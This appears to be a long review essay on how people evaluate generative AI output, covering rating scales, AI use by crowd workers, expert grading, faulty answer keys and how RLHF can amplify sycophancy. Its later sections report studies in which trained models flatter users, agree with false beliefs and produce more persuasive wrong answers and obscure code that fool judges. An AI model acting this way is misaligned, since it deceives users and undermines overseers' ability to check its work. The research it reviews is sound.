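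Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* that studies of computer-generated music use such inconsistent methods that comparing their results is essentially impossible.

### Ratings that hide a preference

The form of a question can also distort the answers, and repeating the study won't correct this. Suppose a judge thinks that every story by system X deserves 3.6 out of 5, while half of system Y's stories deserve 3.4 and half deserve 4.4. On average she prefers Y, by 3.9 to 3.6. But if she can give only whole numbers, every story by X gets a 4, while Y's stories get equal numbers of 3s and 4s, so the ratings favour X by 4 to 3.5.

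Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) that averaging such ratings can reverse a preference between two systems of similar quality. They then tested the standard method on stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early language model. Ninety crowd workers each read stories written for five prompts and rated them from 1 to 5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected judges to prefer each model's stories to those of the next smaller model, and human stories to those of the smallest. They expected no preference between human stories and the largest model's.

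The ratings matched only two of these five expectations. Stories by the second-smallest model and by the human writers both scored higher than the smallest model's. The other two steps up in size made no significant difference, and the largest model scored significantly higher than the human writers.

After reading the stories, the same judges also estimated the chance, from 0 to 100%, that one system was a better writer than another. Their estimates matched all five expectations. With this question, each judge decides how to weigh a system's best stories against its worst, whereas an average fixes the weights.

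Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that a small sample can't explain the failure of the ratings, because they calculated that their tests were almost certain to detect the differences. This is hard to reconcile with their results, because they based the calculation on the differences they had observed, and a test almost certain to detect differences of that size would normally have found them significant. For the two missing preferences, the ratings did differ in the expected direction, by 0.32 and 0.24 points, so more judges might have recovered both.

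The expectation about human stories is also doubtful, because it relied on earlier evidence that people couldn't tell the largest model's text from human writing. The poetry experiments found that people can fail to identify AI poems and still like them better, so the judges may really have preferred the model's stories. The story experiment is good evidence that the form of the question can change the ranking, but weaker evidence that the ratings were wrong in three cases out of five.

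### A test anyone can rerun

In *HYPE*, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) tried to make human evaluation repeatable by fixing every step. Each judge sees 50 real pictures and 50 generated ones, without a time limit, and says which are real. The score is the percentage of mistakes, and guessing would give 50%. Judges must first pass a similar test by getting at least 65% of each kind right, and they earn two cents for each correct answer. An evaluation takes thirty judges ten minutes each and costs about $60 in total.

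The test clearly separated four models that generated small pictures of celebrities' faces, with scores of 50.7%, 40.3%, 10.0% and 3.8%. To check whether the scores would repeat, Zhou and colleagues drew thousands of random samples from the 30 judges' results. The top model's score stayed between 48.2% and 53.1% in 95% of the samples. This range shows how much the score depends on which of the 30 judges are in the sample, but not how a new group would judge a year later, after seeing many more AI pictures.

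The test is cheap and consistent largely because each picture has a right answer, so the researchers can screen judges and pay them for accuracy. They couldn't do that if they asked which picture was more beautiful. Realism also stops being a useful measure once models master it. The top model's fakes already passed as real 62% of the time, although a version trained on larger, sharper faces fooled judges much less often. If every model's pictures looked real, they might all score about 50%, and the test couldn't rank them. Fewer judges would also pass the entrance test, and those who did might be unusually good at spotting fakes.

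### Are the judges still people?

The cheapest judges work through online platforms, and some of them now use AI to do the work. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise texts and checked their keystrokes and prose for signs of AI. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used it. The rate may have been lower for other tasks, because summarising is tedious for people and easy for AI.

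Newer estimates of AI use by participants differ greatly between platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) gave the same five-minute survey to about 50 people on Mechanical Turk and 50 on Prolific, which caters to academic research. It flagged 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk participants for using AI, but only 8% of those on Prolific. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants, and none of those on Prolific, had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign that they were working together.

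A much larger comparison found less AI, but it counted only AI agents that complete a survey on their own. Prolific's research team, which has a commercial interest in the result, recruited 5,200 participants on ten platforms. Bradley, the company's chief executive, wrote in an open letter that detection rates were at or below 1% on every platform except Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a rate of 16% there.

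People who take the survey themselves but get help from a chatbot seem to be more common. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used AI in some of their survey work. CADE's *Study finds AI-generated responses flooding research platforms* describes research at the Max Planck Institute in which nearly half of the respondents had copied and pasted their answers. These figures don't contradict the 8%, because someone who has used AI once may not use it every time, and pasted text may come from somewhere other than a chatbot.

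All of these studies concern surveys or writing tasks, so their rates may not apply to people who compare two poems. The problem might be smaller there, because clicking on a favourite is easy, but it would be harder to detect, because a click leaves no text to analyse. If many workers passed the question to the same chatbot, their verdicts would share its biases, and their high agreement would make the data look good.

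### A panel that meets once

Experts are harder to replace with a chatbot, but they are expensive and have other work. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 specialists in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 questions based on real European cases, such as a personnel decision that requires a German company to consult its works council. Six AI models answered every question. Two experts scored each answer on five qualities, checked it against a list of requirements, and ranked the six answers.

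The answers averaged about 7,500 words, and an expert took around five hours to grade all six. Reading alone would take more than three of those hours at 240 words a minute. In total, the grading took over 4,000 hours.

Fable 5 did best, with satisfactory answers to 56.9% of the questions. Experts also answered 33 questions, and graders who didn't know who had written the answers found 92.4% of them satisfactory. This comparison favors the experts, because they had written the questions they answered and helped draw up the lists of requirements. They had also rewritten their questions, about 30 times on average, until an AI model met no more than 60% of the requirements.

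Two experts who ranked the same answers agreed on the order of only about two pairs in three (a Kendall's tau of 0.34, where 1 means identical rankings). The models still differed enough for a clear ranking to emerge. Arnal and colleagues calculated that 150 questions would have been enough to establish it, which would have taken about 1,500 hours. Ranking several answers at once also saves time. An expert who reads six answers in five hours compares 15 pairs, or one every 20 minutes, although the 15 results aren't independent.

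Adding a seventh model is harder. At 50 minutes per answer, two experts per question would need nearly 700 hours to grade its answers to all 413 questions, or 250 hours for 150 of them. Arnal and colleagues acknowledge that they are losing access to the original experts and that a different panel would produce different scores. If a new model scored 60% with a new panel, it might be better than Fable 5, or its graders might be more lenient. The new panel could also grade some of the old answers to find out, but that would mean more grading for every new model.

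## What happens when the work is too complex for the judge to check?

The specialists who graded business answers for *EuroExec* spent about five hours on six answers, even though they were working in their own fields. Better models can make judging harder by producing longer outputs, making rarer and subtler errors, and doing work that calls for knowledge the judge doesn't have.

An early model asked for a new café's cash forecast might write one page and add up a column wrongly, which anyone with a calculator can find. A better model might build a forty-sheet workbook in which every sum is correct, but count the rent deposit twice, on different sheets. If the café is in Lisbon, the forecast also depends on Portuguese payroll tax, and a judge who knows nothing about that tax can't tell whether the figure is right. With more time, she can read all forty sheets. Extra time helps less with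 the deposit, because she has to suspect a double entry before she will look for one, and it doesn't help with the tax unless she can look up the rules or ask someone.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, which would typically take a world expert up to about a day each. The weaker agents made some mistakes that an expert would have spotted easily. Two of these agents, for example, used five-dimensional formulas in a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 of the problems, made subtler mistakes, such as taking its starting values from a related paper instead of from the question. The problems covered so many specialties that Chandra and colleagues doubt any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them, so no single person could have judged all the answers unaided.

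Judges can lack the right background in the arts too. The essay *when llms can write fiction, how will we know?* discusses a piece of metafiction (fiction about fiction) by an OpenAI model. The essayist found the piece hard to judge because they had read little metafiction and disliked most of what they had read. They also doubt that the average reader can reliably judge models' creative writing, and warn that without a better method, people may end up judging it by their opinion of AI in general.

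### When is checking easier than doing the work?

Checking work is often far easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 works. A computer can also check a formal proof that it could never have found. If all work were like this, a judge could be much less capable than the model she was judging.

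The argument holds when the judge can test the answer directly, but fails when the claim is that something doesn't exist. A judge can quickly confirm that a courier's route visits every stop, but not that no other route is quicker. "This report contains no mistakes" is the same kind of claim. One wrong figure is enough to reject the report, but the judge has to check everything before approving it.

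A judge can check some calculations only by redoing them or by solving the problem another way. One of the physics problems asks when a theoretical black hole reaches a turning point called the Page time. A physicist who had co-written the paper behind the problem needed about a day to adapt the original calculation. Anyone can now mark a submission in seconds by comparing it with that physicist's answer, but a judge without the answer couldn't tell whether the submitted number was right just by looking at it.

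Office work falls somewhere in between. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience set the tasks, and others in the same occupation compared the models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, or about a quarter of the time.

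Whether that saves any time depends on how often the model succeeds. If an expert reviews one attempt and does the whole task herself whenever the attempt isn't good enough, the expected time in minutes is

109 + (share of attempts that fail × 404)

plus the short time the model takes. The model saves time only if it succeeds in more than 109/404, or 27%, of its attempts. GPT-4o's work beat the human expert's 12.5% of the time, so by this standard using it would have taken about 460 minutes, longer than working without it. At GPT-5's 39.0%, the total falls to about 355. With a success rate of 85% it would be about 170 minutes, and the expert would spend nearly two-thirds of that on checking. So even where checking is relatively easy, it takes up more and more of the remaining work as models improve.

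The calculation assumes that the reviewer can tell good work from bad. But these reviewers spent their 109 minutes deciding which piece of work was better, which they could do without finding every mistake. Two experts who judged the same work also agreed only 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues add that the calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

### When errors become rare

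A judge's objections become less believable as a model makes fewer mistakes, even though such a model should be easier to supervise. For example, a judge might catch half of all errors, wrongly flag 5% of good outputs, and review 1,000 outputs each from an older and a newer model.

| | Older model: 300 wrong | Newer model: 20 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs she flags | 150 | 10 |
| Good outputs she flags | 35 | 49 |
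| Total flags | 185 | 59 |
| Share of flags that are mistaken | 19% | 83% |
| Wrong outputs she approves | 150 | 10 |
| Share of approved outputs that are wrong | 18% | 1% |

The judge still catches half of the bad outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, but most of her flags are now wrong because good outputs far outnumber bad ones. At these rates, that happens once fewer than about 9% of the outputs contain errors.

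In other respects she looks better than before. She judges 94% of the newer model's outputs correctly, up from 81.5% for the older one, and anything she approves is much safer to use. However, somebody who approved everything unread would be right 98% of the time. She catches 10 errors and raises 49 false alarms, so her review is worth having only if a missed error does about five times as much harm as a false alarm, even before counting her pay. That makes it clearly worthwhile for catching wrong drug doses, but not for catching clumsy lines in a newsletter.

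Her flags also understate progress. The true error rate fell fifteenfold, from 30% to 2%, but the share of outputs she flags fell only about threefold, from 18.5% to 5.9%, because she would flag 5% of outputs even if the model made no mistakes. If the next model halved the error rate to 1%, she would still flag about 5.5%, and detecting that change would take a very large sample.

The newer model's errors may be subtler as well as rarer. If the judge catches only one in ten of them, 2 of her 51 flags mark real errors.

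Rechecking the flagged outputs takes little work, since there are only 59 in the original example. If a second judge with the same abilities checks them independently, he will on average confirm about 5 of the 10 real errors and 2 or 3 of the 49 false alarms. Most of the confirmed flags are then correct, but they cover only a quarter of the 20 errors.

Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks where experts had preferred the human's work to GPT-5's and asked other experts to rate GPT-5's work. They rated it better than the human's 23% of the time, bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, and acceptable but weaker in most other cases. These verdicts were preferences, so the 23% disagreement with the first experts may reflect taste as much as mistakes by those experts.

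### When the answer key is wrong

An answer key doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the people who write it can make mistakes. Chandra and colleagues at first thought that the best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had failed several physics problems that it had in fact solved. When they went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these, all of Astra's answers to those problems proved right, and its final score was 49 out of 50. The one problem it failed asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. Such a problem is much easier to set than to solve, because whoever sets it can start from the equation.

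A larger audit suggests that this was not unusual. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine six widely used sets of physics questions. Three of the sets drew on existing exercises and exams or had problems of similar difficulty. On those three, the physicists reviewed 152 apparent failures by a leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and blamed the model for only four. They attributed the other 148 to faults in the question, the reference answer or the grading. In one problem, the model had to find the tension in a rope tied around three balls with a fourth resting on top. It answered P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball, and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grading program gave the model zero.

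GPT-5.6 Sol's scores rose sharply after the audit, but not always because it answered more questions correctly. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test written by specialists, its score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but nearly the whole gain came from removing questions. The set shrank from 202 questions to 116, and the number the model got right fell from about 96 to about 91. The increase on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the physics of materials, from 61.0% to 87.2%, is more convincing because the physicists dropped only one question and repaired 29.

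Rechecking only the failures also favours the model. On four of the six sets, the physicists rechecked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. If the model's answer matched a mistake in the answer key, it counted as correct and nobody rechecked it. Such matches may be rare when the answer is a long decimal, which is hard to hit by accident. They could still happen if the model and the expert relied on the same faulty formula, or if the expert had used AI tools to help with the solution, as some of Chandra and colleagues' contributors had. The second review of GPT-5's losing work also favoured the model, since it could only turn losses into wins.

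Programming tests have similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular set of programming problems, are broken. Faulty answer keys hardly mattered when models were weak, because most answers marked wrong really were wrong, but when a model is nearly always right, a mismatch is often a reason to check the key.

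### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Some work has no answer key because nobody knows yet whether it will succeed. In an earlier study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), specialists rated an AI model's research ideas higher than people's. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same researchers had 43 of the ideas carried out. Each participant chose a topic, and the researchers randomly assigned them an idea on it without saying whether it came from a person or the AI. The participants spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. Other specialists, who also didn't know each idea's source, then scored the results from 1 to 10.

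| | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI's ideas ended up behind on every measure, although with only 43 projects that final difference could be chance. For individual ideas, the first scores mostly correlated only weakly with the later ones, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting beforehand tended to score lower for excitement afterwards.

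The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. When they had only a proposal to read, many assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. Once the experiments had been run, reviewers could see whether the method had worked. They also noticed missing comparisons with rival methods, unsuitable measures and high computing costs, which almost nobody had mentioned at the proposal stage.

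Some AI ideas had also promised more than anyone could deliver in three months. Six of the 24 AI ideas called for human participants, such as native speakers of several languages, but the people carrying them out used automatic scoring instead. In one case, the promise of native speakers had been a main reason for the idea's high scores. When Si and colleagues left out those six ideas, the scores of AI ideas still fell more than those of human ideas.

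The later scores were still reviewers' opinions, though informed by the results, so they don't purely measure outcomes. The fall in novelty scores is odd, since an experiment can't make an idea less original. Reviewers may have recognised older work once they saw the details, or disappointing results may have lowered all the scores, as in the halo effect. The ideas were also limited to prompting language models, and the model that wrote them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now old. The study is therefore better evidence about the limits of judging proposals than about what current models can invent.

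Checking work usually takes less time than producing it, but for research proposals the reverse can be true. A model can write one in minutes, while testing these 43 took about 4,400 hours.

### Do judges get worse as models get better?

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) asked 780 online workers whether short stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or a machine. Workers who saw texts by GPT-2, a model from 2019, were right 57.9% of the time. Those who saw texts by its successor, GPT-3, were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%.

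The judges may have scored 50% because the texts were indistinguishable, not because the judges had become careless. But they chose "definitely" for about half of their answers with either model, so those who were guessing didn't realize it.

Clark and colleagues examined a sample of the explanations for GPT-3 and found nearly twice as many comments about form, such as spelling and style, as about content. Form was a poor guide because GPT-3 already wrote fluently. People also disagreed about whether grammatical errors proved that a machine or a person had written the text. Short training hardly helped. Accuracy reached 55% at best, after workers had practised on three examples with explanations, and the gain wasn't statistically significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately.

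By at least one measure, professionals comparing office work also found better models harder to judge. Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts agreed most about the least capable models, whose work was easier to tell from a human expert's. But raw agreement tends to fall as a model catches up with people, even if every judge is as careful as before. GPT-4o's work won only 12.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, two experts who picked at random but favoured the human at that rate would agree 78% of the time. At GPT-5's win rate of 39.0%, they would agree only 52% of the time.

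By the same reasoning, agreement between judges should rise again once the model clearly outperforms the human expert. A 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* reports that the best model's work matched or beat the expert's in about 74% of comparisons, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT‑5.5. Two judges who chose at random, but favoured the model 85% of the time, would agree on about 74% of cases. To learn whether the judging itself has changed, researchers would have to report agreement beyond chance for each model. Patwardhan and colleagues considered two such measures, kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, poorly suited to verdicts that could be a win, a tie or a loss, though alpha can handle ordered categories like these.

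They also suggest replacing the human work with work from stronger and stronger models, so that scores never hit a ceiling. This would make the contests close again, and close contests require more judgments.

### Agreement depends on what judges have to decide

In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers, physicians decided whether a model's answer met a particular criterion, such as asking for missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians and found that the physicians were split in 22.5% of cases. In HealthBench's own comparison, agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%.

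Neither length nor missing expertise appears to be the main difficulty in this data. Longer answers didn't produce significantly more disagreement, and physicians didn't seem to agree more within their own specialty. The evidence on specialty is weak, because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they had judged. Differences in how strict individual physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts.

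Gaps in the conversation mattered more. When it lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds that physicians disagreed were about two and a half times as high, but the odds didn't change when the medical question itself had no settled answer. If someone asks whether to take ibuprofen without mentioning her kidney disease, physicians may make different assumptions about her health. If she does mention it, they can agree on a sensible answer even if the research is inconclusive. But the missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the variation remains unexplained.

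Physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over borderline ones. This is partly true by definition, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured an answer's quality by the share of physicians who passed it. The result was weaker, but still present, when they left out the physician whose verdict they were predicting. The pattern gives some reason to expect more agreement as models improve, because physicians would have fewer borderline answers to disagree about.

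Agreement in other studies ranged from almost perfect to almost none. The first row comes from *MKA* (2026), which tested models on professional tasks in nine fields. The second comes from *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), on financial models built by AI agents, and the third from *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026). In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled what had become of scientific questions.

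| Study | What people had to decide | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Whether work met each pass/fail criterion | 99.8% (kappa 0.996) |
| *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* | How to score parts of a financial model | 89.4% (kappa 0.85) |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | What score an open-ended case answer deserved | 46.7% of pairs of scores within ten percentage points |
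| *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* | What had become of a scientific question | 41–44% (kappa 0.17) |

The rows seem to differ mainly in how much the question leaves to the judge. Checking whether a report states the 2025 revenue takes almost no judgment, whereas deciding how good a strategy is depends almost entirely on it. The measures also differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the range of agreement is too wide for that to explain it. Model capability doesn't explain the range either, because the work in the first row came from leading models and drew the most agreement. That 99.8% agreement isn't the result of lopsided verdicts, since only about 70% of the criteria were met and chance alone would have produced agreement of about 58%.

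That is good evidence that people can still judge at least some of advanced models' work, but it doesn't show that they can judge all of it. A narrow criterion is easy to check because somebody has already decided what matters, but a report could meet every criterion on the list and still recommend a merger that would ruin the company. Three judges can also agree that a calculation looks right when none of them knows enough to see that it is wrong.

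### Following the same judges

None of these studies follows the same judges as models improve. Clark and colleagues showed each worker texts from only one of the two models. Si and colleagues used one set of reviewers to score the proposals and another after the experiments. Patwardhan and colleagues collected verdicts on several generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but report agreement for each model, not for each expert. If judges do worse with a newer model, such studies can't show whether the work became harder to judge or the judges were different people.

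Researchers could test whether AI-generated work is becoming harder to check by inviting the same judges back every year. Each session would mix new outputs with some from a fixed set of old ones, and researchers would plant errors in some of both. They would measure what share of the planted errors each judge catches, and use outputs that specialists had checked thoroughly to measure how often she objects to good work. If she still caught as many errors in the old outputs but fewer in the new ones, the work would have become harder to check. If she caught fewer in both, she would have become worse at checking. She might remember some of the old outputs, so the fixed set would have to be large enough to show her different ones each year. Planted errors may also be easier to find than the ones a strong model makes by itself, in which case the test would overestimate how many real errors she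 catches.

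## What happens when models are trained to please their judges?

A judge's blind spots matter more once developers train a model on her verdicts. If she checks the sums in a report but never the footnotes, training will reduce errors in the sums but not in the footnotes. It may even reward the model for inventing an impressive footnote rather than leaving a claim unsourced.

### From a vote to a habit

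RLHF, the usual method, has three steps. First, judges make many thousands of pairwise comparisons between a model's answers. Second, developers use these choices to fit a **reward model**, a program that can score any answer, because judges are too slow and expensive to rate everything that training produces. Developers often fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula that Arena uses for its rankings, but with a strength for each answer rather than each AI model. Third, they train the original model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

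Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what the third step does to a mistake made in the first. If training reaches its goal exactly, then

new chance of an answer ∝ old chance × e^(β × score)

where β is how hard the training pushes and ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose a user asks, "The capital of Australia is Sydney, isn't it?" Before training, the model agrees in 20% of its answers and corrects the user in the rest. The judges pick the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, perhaps because some believe Sydney is the capital and others find the correction a little rude. Those are odds of 1.5 to 1, so the reward model scores agreeing answers higher by the natural logarithm of 1.5, or 0.405. Each unit of β then multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 1.5.

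| Training strength (β) | Answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

The values of β are only illustrative, but judges who slightly favor wrong answers can evidently produce a model that is wrong nearly every time. Training can only multiply the probability of answers the model might already give, though. If the model had agreed in one answer out of 10,000 before training, it would still agree in only about 0.6% at β = 10. A model that reliably gives correct facts before training is therefore less at risk.

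Shapira and colleagues also show that a few lopsided verdicts can outweigh many close ones. Suppose judges prefer an answer that agrees with the user 60% of the time over nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time over the tenth, which is friendly and well explained. The agreeing answer's average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.095, which slightly favours correcting the user, and hard training would make the friendly correction the model's usual answer. So a model can learn to correct users even when judges prefer agreement to most corrections.

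Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor agreement by adding a mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions and generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then generated several new answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the mistaken belief more often on those 30–40% of questions and less often on the rest. Judges' bias may not explain all of the wrong scores, since a reward model that hasn't learned the capital of Australia can't reliably reward the correction.

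In principle, developers could bring the model back to agreeing 20% of the time just by subtracting 0.405 from the score of every answer that agrees with the mistake about Sydney. But they would need a program that recognises agreement, which is often only implied, and they would have to know which of the user's beliefs are false.

### How much of a winner's lead is error?

A simpler version of the problem arises whenever somebody generates many candidates and keeps the one with the best score. Suppose each score is the candidate's true quality plus a judging error, and the two are independent and normally distributed. The winner will score well above the average candidate, partly because it is better and partly because the judges overrated it. On average, the share of its lead that is error is

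error variance / (quality variance + error variance)

With equal variances, error's share is one half. If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the top poem out of 100 will score about 3.5 points above average but be only about 1.8 points better. If the poems become more alike, so that the variance in quality falls from 1 to 0.25, error's share rises to 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.8. The top poem still scores about 2.8 points above average, but it is only about 0.6 points better.

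This is one way better models could make verdicts less informative, even if no judge gets worse. It isn't inevitable, because better models may also be used for harder tasks, where their attempts vary as much as before.

Choosing from 1,000 poems instead of 100 gives the winner a bigger lead, and the share of that lead due to error stays the same, so selection still helps. Averaging four independent verdicts also helps, because it cuts the error variance to a quarter and brings the share of error from 0.8 back down to 0.5. However, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that raters who work under the same conditions may share their errors.

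The formula also assumes that huge errors are as rare as huge differences in quality. If an occasional candidate fools nearly everyone, for example with a convincing made-up statistic, a larger pool makes such a candidate more likely to win.

### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 judges, from a freelancing site, had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a judge reading at an ordinary speed could read only about a fifth of one. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and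 could run it on their own test cases. Correct verdicts earned higher pay in both tasks.

For the reading task, one reward model was trained on earlier human verdicts on similar arguments, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This was a reasonable substitute for human verdicts, because judges in a pilot had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

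| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier human verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three. The false acceptance figures cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

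Before training, the reading model's invented evidence was sometimes nonsense, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. The programs became harder to follow, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge thought of but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set.

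The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become lazy. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, which made them more accurate and far less misleading to people. The problem was therefore the reward rather than the training method.

### Could the model have learned to be right?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in this experiment's code when they set out to build on it (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). During training, the software had cut the reading passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what was left. The reward models hadn't seen the passages at all. The model therefore had no way to learn which answer was right, though it could still learn to sound right. When Chandna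 and colleagues reran the original training, the model settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time.

They then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much, but not all, of the difference between the two experiments.

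Their rerun covered only the reading task with the Arena reward, and they didn't repeat the part with human judges. They found milder faults in the programming task, where the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged the dense code that confused the judges.

An earlier version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they hid the passages from one of the reward models on purpose, because real judges don't have time to check a long article. The critics answer that the original paper never mentioned this.

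Real people did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, but this isn't good evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The result applies better to work that is too complex for judges to check, where the reward can't depend on whether an answer is true because the judges can't tell. Even there, the experiment leaves out the most important case. Its reading model usually lacked the information to answer correctly, whereas a current model may be able to answer correctly when its judge can't. Researchers could test whether training then favours the true answer or the persuasive one by giving the model the whole passage and fitting the reward model to verdicts from judges who had only three minutes.

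*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some support for the direction of Wen and colleagues' result. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating for satisfaction, a 48% increase. In the paper's test of a marketplace assistant, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements.

### Do people reward agreement?

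Flattery, or sycophancy, is the best-studied way for a model to please its judges without being right. Shapira and colleagues cite a study by Mrinank Sharma and others in which people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views, even after the researchers accounted for truthfulness and other qualities.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. The study included three experiments with 2,405 people. According to its 2025 preprint, participants rated flattering answers 9% higher in quality than other answers and trusted the flattering model more. Fortune (2026) reports that they rated both kinds of answer as about equally objective. If people can't tell that an answer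 is flattering them, telling judges to ignore flattery won't help much.

People also tend to choose flattery when they can compare it with alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% picked the flattering one to continue with, compared with 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice.

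People seem to like flattery only up to a point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated answers to personal and work conflicts, with the answers ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Moderate support improved ratings, but in most conditions raters found the most flattering answers less warm than moderately supportive ones. Training on such ratings should produce a supportive model rather than a grovelling one, though it may still not tell users when they are wrong.

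Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a current model, GPT-5.4-mini. They told it to be objective, mildly flattering or strongly flattering, or gave it no special instructions. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6% and the strongly flattering version 8.7%. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions, and another 198 got feedback from one of them on emails they had written.

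People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They didn't rate either flattering version significantly higher or lower than the ordinary one. This fits the idea of a limit, but it also means that a developer who looked only at these ratings would have little reason to avoid the version that nearly always gave in. With only about 50 people per version, each study could have missed moderate differences. Participants also had little chance to notice inaccuracy, because policy opinions and emails rarely have one right answer. The final emails were about equally good whichever version had helped.

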